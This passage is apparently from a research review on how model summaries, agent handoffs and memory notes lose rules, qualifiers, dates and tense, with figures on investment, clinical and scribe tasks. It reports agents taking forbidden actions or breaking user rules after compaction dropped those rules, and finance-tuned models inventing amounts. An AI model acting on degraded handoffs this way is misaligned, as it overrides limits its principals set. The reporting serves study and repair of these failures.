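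In the swap experiment, one model wrote the summary and another acted on it. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent broke one of the five company-specific rules, with 15 runs per cell.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM-5.1 | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 53% | 47% |

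GLM looked safe when it worked from its own summaries, but it broke the rules in more than half of the runs when it worked from another model's. DeepSeek's violations fell from 93% to 13% when it worked from GLM's summaries. Chen concludes that the failures come from the summariser and not the agent. The table supports a slightly weaker claim, that the summary mattered more but a careful agent still did less harm with a bad one. Violation rates ranged from 9% to 60% across summarisers, averaged over agents, and from 29% to 56% across agents, averaged over summaries.

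Chen also edited a single summary for GLM. The agent broke the rule in 60% of runs when the summary omitted it, and in none when Chen put it back. GLM obeyed the rule throughout an uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens, so the length of that history didn't cause the violations.

When Chen cut the maximum summary length from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that included the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and the violation rate rose from 7% to 28%.

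### Keeping the rule outside the summary

With pinning, the software stores the rule separately from the summary and adds it back word for word after every compaction. In Chen's tests, this took about 47 tokens, and violations fell from 30% to zero across all seven models. The agents didn't become overcautious either, completing 99% of permitted actions with the rule pinned, compared with 90% with the full history. Pinning suits numeric limits particularly well because a program copies the text, so the model can't change a digit.

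Pinning worked better in Chen's tests than restating the rule did in the inbox experiment, where 13% of sessions still ended in deletions. This could be because Chen's agents had to make only one decision, while the inbox agent kept working through its emails and had many chances to break the rule. It could also be because the inbox agent was a different model.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues used a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to identify the rules worth pinning. It read each user message as it arrived and added any lasting rule to a list, which the software attached to every summary. The list captured between 90% and 95% of the inserted rules, including 90.3% in the stitched-together chats where the added instruction had reached at most 37.6%.

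This method protects numbers less well than a verbatim copy would. The small model rewrites each rule as one sentence and could change a value in doing so, and the judge accepted paraphrases. The list also only grows, so if a user raised the retry limit from 7 to 10, both limits could end up on it, and the agent would have to work out which was current.

### Facts that travel without their restrictions

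The same kind of loss can happen when one agent briefs another. Wang, Goyal and colleagues wrote 36 short workplace scenarios for *Facts Without Rules* (2026), each with about one fact the next agent needed and two restrictions. In one scenario, a person is unavailable because of an appointment with an immigration lawyer, and the final note must not mention the appointment. Other restrictions were hedges such as "not confirmed", which is a qualifier like "unaudited".

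A judge scored each item 1 if it survived intact, 0.75 if it was paraphrased, 0.35 if it was weakened and 0 if it was omitted. The table compares ordinary handoffs with handoffs limited to a single 25-word sentence.

| Model | Restrictions, ordinary handoff | Restrictions, 25 words | Facts, 25 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.954 | 0.690 | 0.997 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.880 | 0.580 | 0.972 |
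| Qwen3-32B | 0.915 | 0.557 | 0.977 |

This study does separate omission from alteration. Under the 25-word cap, 25% to 39% of the restrictions disappeared and 1% to 7% survived in a weakened form, but none of the facts disappeared.

The source texts averaged only 29 words, so most handoffs had to lose just a few words to fit the cap, and the models tended to cut them from the restrictions. The design made this somewhat likely, because a single sentence had to fit one fact and two restrictions, and the next agent needed the fact for its task. The restrictions concerned who could know something or how certain it was, so the results don't cover numeric limits. They do suggest that models are more likely to keep an amount than the word "unconfirmed" beside it.

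Wang, Goyal and colleagues tested whether restrictions get lost because models treat them as background. They changed the label on the restrictions from "context" to "instructions" and left the wording alone. The survival score rose or fell by no more than about 0.07. A stronger instruction about what to prioritise raised Qwen3's score by about 0.13 but didn't reliably help DeepSeek.

Without a hard cap, an instruction to preserve the restrictions had effects much like those in Zeng's relay. The instruction raised DeepSeek's score from 0.781 to 0.949 but did not improve GPT-5-mini's, which was already 0.976.

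The researchers also varied how firmly a handoff stated a restriction and counted how often the next agent disclosed the protected fact. GPT-5-mini disclosed it in 44 of 48 outputs when there was no restriction, and still did so in 35 when the restriction was weakened to vague advice to "use discretion". When the handoff plainly stated that the fact was confidential, the model disclosed it in 2.

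### A requirement that turns into advice

A rule can also lose its force while every detail in it stays correct. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document that nobody may send before a security review. The first agent correctly reports that the approval is missing. The handoff includes this but describes the approval as a formality that shouldn't hold up the deadline, and the next agent asks to send the document.

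Their tasks involve missing approvals and similar obstacles, but a summary could lose a numeric limit in the same way. "Never pay more than $50,000 without approval" might become "payments are normally under $50,000". The amount is correct and still refers to payments, so a program that compared figures would not detect the change.

In the experiments, handoffs compressed over several steps weakened or lost the requirement in 97.2% of cases, and the next agent chose a forbidden action in 31.9%. The first figure combines softened requirements with missing ones, so it doesn't show how common softening alone is. The second depends heavily on the set-up, because the researchers told the next agent to treat the handoff as authoritative and to let mere caveats pass. Some of the other handoff conditions also encouraged weakening the requirement, for example by leaving the check to somebody else.

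The repairs are more informative because Sun and colleagues applied them to the same 64 damaged handoffs. Without repairs, the handoffs led to forbidden actions in 85.2% of runs. The rate fell to zero when the researchers added to each handoff an explicit instruction to stop, the missing condition, the person who could resolve it, and a permitted alternative. When they left out only the instruction to stop, the rate was 7.0%.

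Telling the next agent to check for authorisation worked nearly as well, with forbidden actions in 1.6% of runs. But this didn't fix the handoff itself, so a later agent working from it without the same prompt would face the original risk.

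## Company filings summarised for an investment decision

When Wang, Goyal and colleagues limited models to 25 words for a handoff, the models kept the facts and cut the restrictions on them. Company reports contain many figures that need such restrictions. For instance, a quarter's revenue growth may depend on one large order that management mentions two pages later. If a summary gives the correct growth rate but omits the order, an investor may make a different decision than they would have made knowing about it.

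### Twenty bullet points from a quarterly report

*When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, June 2026) measured how often this happens, using documents from companies in the S&P 100, an index of large American firms. The study used the section of 300 quarterly reports in which management discusses the results, and transcripts of 297 earnings calls, on which executives take analysts' questions.

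GPT-5.4-mini compressed each document into 20 bullet points, about 4% of the original length. A second model then estimated the probability that the company's shares would lose more than 5% over the next quarter ("bear"), gain more than 5% ("bull"), or land somewhere in between ("neutral"). It did this three times with the full document and three times with the bullets, and the researchers averaged each set. The outcome with the highest average probability counts as the decision. A summary flips the decision if the model reaches a different one from the bullets than from the full document.

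Some decisions would change even without summarising, because a model doesn't always give the same answer to the same text. For comparison, the models also reread the full documents. The rates below are averages for two decision models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5.

| What the decision model read | Flips, quarterly reports | Flips, earnings calls |
|---|---|---|
| The full document again | 7.0% | 5.7% |
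| Summary from a plain prompt | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| Summaries of separate chunks, joined together | 30.1% | 29.8% |
| Summary from a prompt that asks for context | 21.2% | 22.1% |
| Two models' summaries merged into one | 25.6% | 21.7% |
| The better of two summaries, after a check against the source | 19.5% | 19.9% |
| Text pruned by LongLLMLingua | 43.0% | 40.8% |
| Text pruned by LLMLingua | 49.8% | 59.7% |

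With the plain prompt, the summary itself probably changed the decision for about a quarter of the quarterly reports. The two pruning programs delete the words a small model rates least informative. This leaves broken sentences, so the programs' high rates are weak evidence about written summaries.

Longer summaries helped only partly. In a smaller test of summaries with 5 to 40 bullets, the flip rate stayed well above the rereading rate even at 40 bullets. The choice of summariser also mattered. When Lee and colleagues compared four models' summaries of the same documents, summaries from any two models led to the same decision only about 75% of the time.

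The study compares each decision with the one made from the full document, not with how the shares later performed, so a flip isn't necessarily a mistake. The decision models were also small and cheap, and a human analyst might react differently to the same bullets.

### Four correct figures and a different decision

Suppose a company reports revenue of $448 million, up 12% from $400 million a year earlier, and an operating profit of $60 million, up 20% from $50 million. Further down, management explains that $30 million of the revenue came from customers who ordered early to avoid a price rise, and that $14 million of the profit came from a legal settlement. A model writes:

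> Revenue rose 12% to $448 million. Operating profit rose 20% to $60 million.

All four figures are correct. But excluding the early orders, revenue grew by only 4.5%, to $418 million, and excluding the settlement, profit fell by 8%, to $46 million. The customers who ordered early will also buy less next quarter, which the investor is trying to predict.

A decision model might give the full report probabilities of 0.35 for bear, 0.45 for neutral and 0.20 for bull, and the summary 0.10, 0.35 and 0.55. The decision flips from neutral to bull. Lee and colleagues also measure the size of such a shift, as half the sum of the changes in the three probabilities:

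½ × (0.25 + 0.10 + 0.35) = 0.35.

In the experiment, the average shift for quarterly reports was 0.153 with the plain prompt and 0.050 on rereading. A shift of 0.153 can overturn a lead of up to about 0.3 if all the shifted probability moves from the leading outcome to the runner-up. The flips were therefore not confined to documents on which the model was almost evenly split.

One of the study's cases involves no figures. On an earnings call, management at the defence company Lockheed Martin said the opportunity from Golden Dome, a missile-defence programme, was too fluid to quantify, and warned that it could not rule out further problems on some older programmes. GPT-5.4-mini's summary called munitions and Golden Dome "the main new upside" and left out the warning. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's summary kept both qualifications. Gemini's decision was neutral when it was given the full transcript or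 DeepSeek's summary, but bull when it was given GPT-5.4-mini's.

### Headlines without their context

To find out what the summaries had lost, Lee and colleagues had a model split each document into single facts and sort them into three groups. Headline facts carry the main signal, such as a rise in revenue. Context facts change how someone should read a headline fact, for example by giving a comparison, a one-off cause or a caveat. The third group is boilerplate.

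Context made up 25% of the facts in the quarterly reports but only 9% of the facts in their summaries. The earnings calls were shorter, and their summaries kept most of the context.

The researchers then added some of the omitted facts to the end of the summaries that had flipped a decision. For quarterly reports, adding contextual facts restored the original decision in 37% of cases, while adding the same number of boilerplate or randomly chosen facts restored it in 16% to 19%. For earnings calls, the figures were 33% for contextual facts and 19% to 27% for the other two kinds.

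The gap of about 20 points for quarterly reports is a better estimate of context's contribution than the 37%, since adding almost any text seems to reverse some flips. Even that gap partly reflects how the facts were sorted. The sorting model had to classify facts by whether removing them would change how the decision model interpreted a headline, so the "context" group should contain the facts most likely to matter. Lost context is probably one important cause of the flips, but most flips persisted after the researchers restored it.

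The plain prompt made the loss more likely. It told the model to select the 20 most material facts and put "exactly ONE fact or figure" in each bullet. The model would have to split "revenue rose 12%, mostly because of early orders" into two bullets, and it might then drop the second, because early orders look much less important on their own than total revenue.

Losing a qualifier can matter even when the rest of the fact is kept. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), a study of how to detect errors in financial summaries, treats omitted qualifiers as a separate type of error and gives the example of "may acquire" becoming "will acquire". Medical summaries have the same problem. In *Possible or Definite?* (2026), three models summarising clinical notes preserved the uncertainty of a diagnosis only 43% to 46% of the time, and 56% to 63% with a prompt designed to prevent the error.

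### Asking for the context

Lee and colleagues' second prompt kept the limit of 20 bullets but asked for the details needed to interpret each point. Any number had to keep the comparison or other context that gave it meaning. Flips fell from 31.5% to 21.2% for quarterly reports. For earnings calls, where less context had gone missing, they fell only from 24.9% to 22.1%, a drop that could be due to chance.

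This prompt also stated that the bullets would be used to make a bear, neutral or bull judgement, and that they should lead to the same judgement as the full source. Some of the improvement may therefore come from stating the summary's purpose, which an agent's compaction prompt usually can't do.

The most elaborate method started with two summaries from this prompt, one by GPT-5.4-mini and one by DeepSeek-V4-Flash. An agent looked for differences between them, searched the source for the relevant passages, and chose the summary that overstated the source less. It could not edit either summary, because in early trials its edits tended to damage the context preserved in the summaries. This method had the lowest average flip rates, but its advantage over the context prompt alone could be due to chance.

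Lee and colleagues also tried the summaries in a commercial product that forecasts share prices. They scored the forecasts by how well the predicted ranking of companies matched their ranking by actual returns in the next quarter. Forecasts from the checked summaries scored 8.3% higher than those from the full documents and 23.8% higher than those from plain summaries, which puts the plain summaries about 12.5% below the full documents. This suggests that a good summary can be more useful than its source, but the paper gives only relative changes, so the absolute differences may be small.

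### The right number from the wrong row

A summary can also attach a correct figure to the wrong thing. *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) tested how often Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash do this. The models wrote short reports answering 540 questions about company filings. For each figure, a program checked separately whether the digits and arithmetic matched the source and whether the figure referred to the right company, item, period, unit and scope.

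The digits and arithmetic were right for 99.0% of Claude's figures, 98.8% of GPT's and 95.2% of DeepSeek's. Most of the faulty figures, 68% to 82% depending on the model, had the right digits and arithmetic but referred to the wrong thing. In one case, GPT-6 Astra had to find how many shares the investment group Point72 held in the games company Take-Two at the end of 2022. It answered 256, the holding of one firm in the group, but the whole group held 2,854,645. In another case, Claude read a column of dollars as thousands of dollars and turned $542 into $0.54 million.

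The category includes correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs as well as misattached figures. Without the arithmetic cases, it still accounted for 54% to 72% of the faulty figures. Some of the errors about shareholdings also arose because the search step missed some of the evidence needed. The models did much better on ordinary financial statements, where Claude and GPT attached at least 98% of their figures correctly.

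Even a low error rate affects many memos when each contains dozens of figures. In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) had four agents write 1,440 investment memos of about a thousand words each, using only official company documents. Those documents contradicted 1.2% to 1.8% of the claims, but 37% to 41% of the memos contained at least one contradicted claim.

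Codex, running GPT-5.5, made at least one error in 37% of its memos. The memos averaged 63 claims, of which 1.77% were wrong, so if errors were independent, about 68% of memos would have contained at least one (1 − 0.9823⁶³). The observed rate was lower because the errors came in clusters of about three per affected memo. A third of the errors were false statements that a company had not disclosed a figure. One memo on Home Depot described the growth in comparable sales as "not disclosed" in three sections, although the earnings release gave it as 0.8%. This is worse than an ordinary omission because a reader who believes the memo has no reason to look the figure up.

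A human check of 200 claims marked as contradicted confirmed 188 of the contradictions. The paper's check of claims marked as correct is unfinished and its results are left blank, so the number of errors the program missed is unknown.

### Models trained on financial writing

Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, found that extra financial training made a model worse at handling these figures. Their September study compared the original Mistral-7B, an older open model with 7 billion parameters, with two versions that had further training. The first learned from about 1,000 examples of financial writing. The second also learned from 500 questions and answers about finance and 2,000 calculation exercises.

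All three summarised 240 short financial texts, 80 of them from real annual reports and the rest artificial. Half the texts contained no absolute amounts. Li and Liu sorted invented content into three levels by how hard it is to detect, and calculated the share of summaries with at least one case.

| Level | Example | Original model | Financial writing | Writing, questions and calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
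| Overt: an amount with a currency | "USD 1.3 billion" | 5.4% | 82.5% | 90.8% |
| Covert-explicit: an amount without a currency | "3.3 billion" | 3.3% | 34.6% | 45.8% |
| Covert-implicit: an unsupported claim about a trend or state | "revenue increased" | 17.9% | 3.8% | 13.3% |

A program can find the first kind by searching for currency signs. The second requires comparing each number with the source, and the third requires understanding the sentence. (The paper's abstract gives 98% for the last model's overt inventions, but its tables give 90.8%.)

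The original model's rates are too high, because nearly all the amounts counted as overt inventions were real and copied correctly, and most of the implicit inventions were trends that the source did mention. The figures in the second row are probably too low, because the program missed 47% of the covert-explicit inventions in a comparison with human labels.

The trained models inserted stock phrases regardless of what the source contained. The phrase "operating cash flow of USD" appeared in 97% of the first version's summaries, and "USD 1011 million" appeared in half of the second version's. One source text, from the chip company Nvidia, reported 142% growth in data-centre revenue and gave no dollar amounts. The original model kept the 142%. The version with calculation training wrote that data-centre revenue had risen 14% to USD 1.1 billion, and added an operating cash flow of USD 1011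 million. It had apparently learned to include such figures in a financial summary, but not to take them from the source.

Li and Liu conclude that training a model in numeracy makes it invent more. The calculation exercises improved arithmetic. A version trained only on them came within 1% of the right answer on 32% of test calculations, while the original model never did. More training alone doesn't explain the rise in invention, because a model trained on 3,500 examples of financial writing made overt inventions in only 64.6% of its summaries. But that model often repeated one sentence until it ran out of space, which left it less room to invent.

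Both trained versions did far worse than the original on artificial texts and on excerpts from real annual reports. The effect of calculation training is less certain. On artificial texts, the version trained only on financial writing made overt inventions in about 79% of summaries, and the version with added calculation training did so in 97.5%. On the real excerpts, the rate was lower with calculation training, at 77.5% compared with 90%. The second version had also trained on questions and answers, so the experiment can't attribute either difference to the calculation exercises alone.

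It also has some support from other models. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fin-RATE*, tested 17 models on questions about company filings. They found that the finance-trained models invented content more often than the others, and attribute this to "template-based guessing". One finance-trained model, Fin-R1, had the highest accuracy on questions about a single passage, at 57.5%, but scored only 3.3% when it had to compare companies. All the finance-trained models in the two studies were small, so the results don't show whether the same training would harm a leading model.

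### Rejecting doubtful answers

If the model can't be relied on, a separate program can decide which of its answers to let through. Guan, Chen and colleagues described such a system in *FinVerify* (November 2026). They started from 357 recorded answers by financial agents and sorted the 190 wrong ones into five classes.

| Class of error | Answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal integrity: wrong or unavailable period | 3 | Comparing Walmart's 2025 figure with Tesla's 2024 figure |
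| Source fidelity: missing, wrong or unsupported evidence | 145 | Using the wrong table and reporting that Walmart's income abroad fell 8.9%, when it rose 65.6% |
| Comparability: figures on different bases | 8 | Dividing a Caterpillar segment's revenue by the wrong total |
| Accounting integrity: arithmetic or sign | 2 | Calculating a change of −$6 million and reporting an increase |
| Financial-model fidelity: wrong formula or interpretation | 32 | Calling 43.3% of Apple's lease obligations "the majority" |

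Source fidelity errors make up 76% of the total and arithmetic errors 1%, so repeating an agent's calculations would catch very few errors. The source fidelity class also includes figures from the wrong table and claims with no evidence, so the 76% doesn't measure miscopied digits alone. Claude Haiku 4.5 assigned each error to a class in a single call, and nobody checked the labels by hand.

FinVerify uses a language model to identify the figures behind an answer, along with their periods and units and a quotation from the source for each. An ordinary program discards any quotation that isn't in the source, then runs whichever of the five checks apply. It accepts the answer if every check passes and rejects it if one finds a violation. If the evidence is insufficient, it abstains. On the 357 answers, it did as follows:

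| | Correct answers (167) | Wrong answers (190) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 69 | 21 |
| Rejected | 65 | 135 |
| Abstained | 33 | 34 |

FinVerify accepted 90 answers, of which 69 were correct, a precision of 76.7%. Accepting all 357 answers would have given a precision of 46.8%, because 167 were correct. FinVerify reached a decision on 81.2% of answers (its coverage).

That coverage figure makes the system look more useful than it is, because it counts rejections as decisions. FinVerify passed only a quarter of the answers, holding back 169 wrong ones but also 98 of the 167 correct ones. Somebody who needed all 357 answers would have to redo or review 267 of them, and nearly a quarter of the 90 that passed would still be wrong. About half of the answers it abstained on were correct, but a reviewer can at least see that those questions are still open. A third of the rejected answers were also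 correct, even though a rejection looks final.

A language model acting as judge, by contrast, accepted 155 of the correct answers but also 120 of the wrong ones, for a precision of 56.4%. The comparison somewhat favours FinVerify because it could read tables from the companies' annual reports that the judge did not have. Guan and colleagues had also designed the five checks around the same 190 errors, so precision on new answers could be lower.

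FinVerify rejected far fewer correct answers when the source was easier to check. American companies file their accounts with machine-readable labels that also specify which items make up each total. On 600 questions about such totals, FinVerify accepted 484 correct answers and one wrong one, rejected 17 correct ones and abstained on four. In one wrong answer that it rejected, a model gave Texas Instruments' current assets as $8,946 million. The model had correctly added four figures from the filing but left out the fifth item listed in the company's labels, inventory of $4,804 million. The true total was $13,750 million.

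## Dates and sequences in clinical summaries and agent memory

Company filings usually state the period that a figure covers, but people talking about their own affairs use phrases like "yesterday" or "since last week". The meaning of these phrases depends on when they were said, so a model can copy one exactly and still pass on the wrong date.

### When "yesterday" moves

Suppose the policyholder in the burst-pipe claim emails the insurer on Monday 16 March 2026: "The pipe burst on Saturday, a plumber came yesterday and a carpet fitter is coming tomorrow." On Friday 20 March the agent's context fills up. The summary keeps the sentence word for word but drops the date of the email, so the next model to read it works out the dates as if the email had been written on Friday.

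| In the email | Counted from Monday 16 March | Counted from Friday 20 March |
|---|---|---|
| The pipe burst "on Saturday" | 14 March | 14 March |
| A plumber came "yesterday" | 15 March | 19 March |
| A carpet fitter comes "tomorrow" | 17 March | 21 March |

"Saturday" happens to still give the right date, which makes things worse, because the plumber now seems to have come five days after the burst instead of one. The insurer may ask why the policyholder waited. An instruction to copy the sentence verbatim would not have helped, because it was copied verbatim. It no longer comes with the date from which to count, and only a program with a calendar could detect that its meaning has changed.

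A claim also has several dates that a summary could give as its date. The pipe burst on 14 March, but the policyholder reported it on 16 March. "The claim of 16 March" contains a real date, but an agent that mistook that for the date of the burst could apply the wrong terms if the policy had renewed between the two dates.

A summary can lose the order of events even when every date is right. Suppose the insurer approves a new carpet on the morning of 17 March and the fitter lays it that afternoon. A summary that lists "carpet laid, 17 March" and "approval, 17 March" does not show which came first, and the payment may depend on that order.

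Designers of agent memory, which stores notes from one conversation for use in later ones, disagree about when to convert relative dates such as "yesterday" to calendar dates. *LycheeMemory V2* (2026) has the model convert them as it writes the note, provided the software supplies the date of the conversation. *Memory-R2* (2026) leaves the conversion until somebody asks a question, and tells the model to count from the date of the stored note instead of the date of the question. *TiMem* (2026) forbids its summariser to work out calendar dates. Converting early lets the model use the conversation's date while it is still available, but any mistake is stored in the note. Late conversion preserves the speaker's words but works only if each note keeps its own date, because "yesterday" can mean two different days once a summary merges two conversations.

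### Calls about heart attacks

When a hospital can't perform the urgent procedure that reopens a blocked artery, its doctors phone a larger hospital to arrange a transfer. *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients* (Wrenn, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) tested summaries of 31 such calls from the first half of 2024. Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, transcribed the recordings, and GPT-4o summarised the transcripts. Two junior doctors listened to each call and rated its summary.

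Two of the 31 summaries listed events in the wrong order. Seven gave a time that nobody had stated in the call, either a clock time or the time since the chest pain began. The prompt's request for "the number of minutes since the chest pain started" encouraged this. Calculating that number may require subtracting one clock time from another. The prompt didn't include the time of the call, so if the doctor says the pain started at two o'clock and neither caller mentions the current time, the model has no way to calculate the answer.

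The raters marked down anything they couldn't verify in the recording, including sensible inferences. The paper doesn't report how many of the seven times were wrong, so the 23% is a rate of unsupported times, some of which may have been correct. Wrenn and colleagues suggest asking for whatever the callers said about when the symptoms started. The summary could then repeat "two o'clock" and leave the subtraction to someone who knows the current time.

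The raters mentioned misreported vital signs only once. Several times, though, a summary named the right drug but listed it as given when the referring doctor had only considered it or had it ready. A doctor who believes the patient has already had the drug may decide not to give it.

Transcription mistakes don't readily explain these errors. Whisper got 70 of 4,865 words (1.4%) wrong in the six transcripts the team checked. However, a wrong dose counts the same as a wrong "the" in that rate, and the team didn't analyse which words were wrong.

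Models made similar mistakes in older tests that used written notes instead of speech. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits. One summary misreported a painkiller that a doctor had ordered but the patient never received, and two gave an interim plan as the final one. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* (Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o at first attributed events from earlier hospital stays to the current visit, so the researchers added three physician-written examples to each prompt. These models are now several generations old, and their error rates are of historical interest.

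### Dating 15,891 events

*CliniCIRCA* (Zhang, Ishfaq and colleagues, September 2026) gives a much better measure of how often a model misdates events when it works from text alone. In the study, Gemini 2.5 Pro split 52 hospital discharge summaries, written by doctors in free prose, into 15,891 single events. It then dated each event, using the patient's date of birth and the dates of admission and discharge as anchors. It could also label an event as "before admission" or as impossible to date.

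Reviewers guided by clinicians checked every event and found 629 errors, 608 of which involved time. The model got the time wrong for just under 4% of events and made other errors in 0.13%. Time errors appeared in 50 of the 52 documents.

In 175 cases the model dated something that should have had no date. Most of these (151) were medicines the patient was already taking before admission, which the model tended to tie to the admission date. A doctor reading that timeline could conclude that the hospital had started a drug the patient had taken for years. Whether some of these count as errors depends on the study's rules, since a patient on a long-term medicine was taking it on the day of admission. Other dates were less precise than the text allowed, or belonged to a range with a wrong start or end.

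The researchers also used a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to check the same events for errors. It reported 602 errors about time, almost the same total as the human reviewers, but it missed 169 of the 175 unwarranted dates. The totals were close because it also reported errors that the reviewers had not found, many of them disputes about how precise a date or range should be.

Gemini 2.5 Pro then turned the corrected timelines into prose summaries about two thirds as long as the original documents. This time the reviewers confirmed only 39 errors across the 52 summaries, though the true number is probably higher because they checked only the errors that Gemini 3.1 Pro had flagged. The contrast still suggests that working out when something happened is the hard part, since the model mostly has to copy once each event has an explicit date.

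Gemini 2.5 Pro was released in 2025, but other models share the weakness. Zhang and colleagues compared eleven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, and every one scored lower on dates than on preserving the meaning of events.

### Misheard doses

An AI scribe produces a medical note from the audio of a consultation. *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (2026) describes two stages, in which speech recognition produces a transcript and a language model turns it into a note. If speech recognition writes "100mg" for "10mg", an example from *WER is Unaware* (2025), the note will be wrong even if the language model copies the dose exactly, and a reviewer would need the recording to find the right dose.

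Sometimes the error is already in the recording. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, interpreters made 20 mistakes in simulated consultations, and two commercial AI scribes repeated 11 and 12 of them in their notes.

Few studies of scribes count errors in doses and dates separately. Draper, Cox and colleagues tested seven commercial products in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* (2025). They give "1 week, rather than 1 year" as an example of a factual inaccuracy, but don't report how many inaccuracies involved a duration or a dose. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) used a language model to summarise complaints from users. Users complained of incomplete or inaccurate tapering schedules, where a patient steps down through several doses in a set order, but the summary gives no count.

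Menz, Scarfo and colleagues (2026) give separate counts in *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*. Ten pharmacists wearing camera glasses recorded 100 simulated interviews about patients' medicines. Gemini 2.5 Pro filled in a record from each interview twice, once with the video and once with the sound alone.

| Field | Correct with video | Correct with sound only |
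|---|---|---|
| Strength and form of the medicine | 362 of 372 | 105 of 372 |
| Dosing directions | 369 of 372 | 339 of 372 |
| Name, date of birth and allergies | 288 of 300 | 272 of 300 |

Across all fields, 358 of the 410 errors made from sound alone were omissions. Many of the missing strengths were probably printed on the box and never spoken, in which case better summarising could not have recovered them.

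With video, the model recorded nine of the 100 dates of birth incorrectly, a much higher error rate than for doses. It also wrote 160 mg for a 145 mg tablet, gave the wrong duration of use three times, and replaced an instruction to take a medicine "when required" with a schedule of "one or two tablets at night".

The counts don't show whether the model misheard speech, misread a label or wrote the record incorrectly. Accuracy on patient details ranged from 80% to 100% across different pharmacists' recordings. The model filled in the same form each time, so some of the variation may come from how clearly people spoke or held things up to the camera, but Menz and colleagues couldn't determine the cause.

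### "Is working" becomes "works"

People convey time through verb forms as well as dates, and a memory note can lose that information too. "I'm working at Corvida" (an invented company) presents the job as current and possibly temporary, while "I work at Corvida" suggests a settled arrangement. If a note records the first sentence as "The user works at Corvida", the name is intact and nothing in the note is false, but a later reader has less reason to wonder whether the job has ended.

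In *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts*, Panthi, Yeamin and colleagues (2026) measured this loss with pairs of statements that differed only in verb form. The pairs covered eight kinds of fact, including jobs, lodgings, vehicles and evening classes. Three models wrote a memory note for each statement. In 210 of 381 pairs, the model changed the progressive form ("is working") to the simple form ("works") and kept the simple form in the other statement. The reverse never happened. Eight other models showed the same pattern, as did three released memory systems, mem0, Graphiti and Letta.

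The complete absence of reversals may reflect the usual style of notes about a user. These are normally in the third person and the simple present, and a model that put everything into that style would produce no reversals. On real statements from chat logs and existing memory tests, the three models flattened between 5 and 9 of the 27 to 29 present-tense examples that had no other time cue, well below the 55% for the invented pairs.

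More explicit wording was sometimes lost too. DeepSeek V4 Flash removed "for now" and "at the moment" from all its notes, usually leaving only a date. The date shows how old the fact is, but not whether the user expected it to last.

Panthi and colleagues then told the models to preserve the speaker's tense, convert relative dates to calendar dates and avoid adding words such as "currently". The table gives the share of "is working" statements that did not keep that form.

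| Model writing the note | Ordinary prompt | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.9% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 68.0% | 52.0% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 56.7% | 46.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 41.6% | 38.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 39.1% | 42.2% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 59.4% | 100% |

This result is far less dependable than the one the verbatim instruction achieved in Zeng's relay. A model can copy a name exactly while rewriting a sentence in the third person, but preserving the tense restricts how it can rewrite the sentence. It is unclear why the instruction made OLMo flatten everything.

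### Acting on an old note

Whether the verb matters depends on the model that reads the note. In a further test, each model received a dated note and a request that relied on it. The model could complete the request using the stored fact or first ask the user to confirm that the fact was still true. The researchers chose the age of the notes separately for each model so that no model would always act or always ask.

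| Model reading the note | Age of note | Acted without asking on "works" | Acted without asking on "is working" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 8 months | 64% | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 month | 46% | 39% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1 month | 53% | 49% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 3 months | 58% | 66% |

The difference for DeepSeek could be due to chance, and Kimi, which the researchers added later, showed the opposite difference. The verb made no difference for some models. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 checked every note that was at least a month old, and Gemma 4 31B never checked. The test counted how often a model acted without checking, not how often the action was wrong, so the size of the practical harm is unknown.

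The most promising remedy was to keep the user's own sentence. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote up 120 facts twice, once as ordinary notes and once as records with separate fields for the user's words, a short restatement, the grammatical form and the date. The ordinary notes lost the "is working" form in 99 of 120 statements, and GLM-5.2 then treated "works" and "is working" almost alike. With the records, GLM-5.2 acted only on the "works" version in 113 pairs and only on the "is working" version in 18.

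Extra fields can mislead models, though. Graphiti has a field for the date a fact stops being true, which stays empty if nobody has given one. When the researchers displayed the empty field as "valid until: not set", every model they tested judged the "is working" facts more likely to still be true.

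## Measuring whether the figures in a summary match its source

Panthi and colleagues could count lost verb forms because they had written many of the test statements themselves. A program that checks the figures in an ordinary summary has to find each one, match it to the corresponding figure in the source, and decide how close the two must be to count as a match.

### Picking the summary with the best-supported figures

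Zhao, Cohen and Webber described an early program of this kind, HERMAN, in *Reducing Quantity Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2020). HERMAN took several machine-written summaries of an article and tagged the quantities in each, including dates, percentages and sums of money. A small neural network then compared each summary with the article, labelled each quantity as verified or unverified, and scored the whole summary. HERMAN selected the summary with the highest score.

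The network learned from pairs of summaries. Each pair contained a human-written summary, which was treated as verified, and a copy in which a program had replaced the quantities with others of the same type from the article. The network told the two apart with 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

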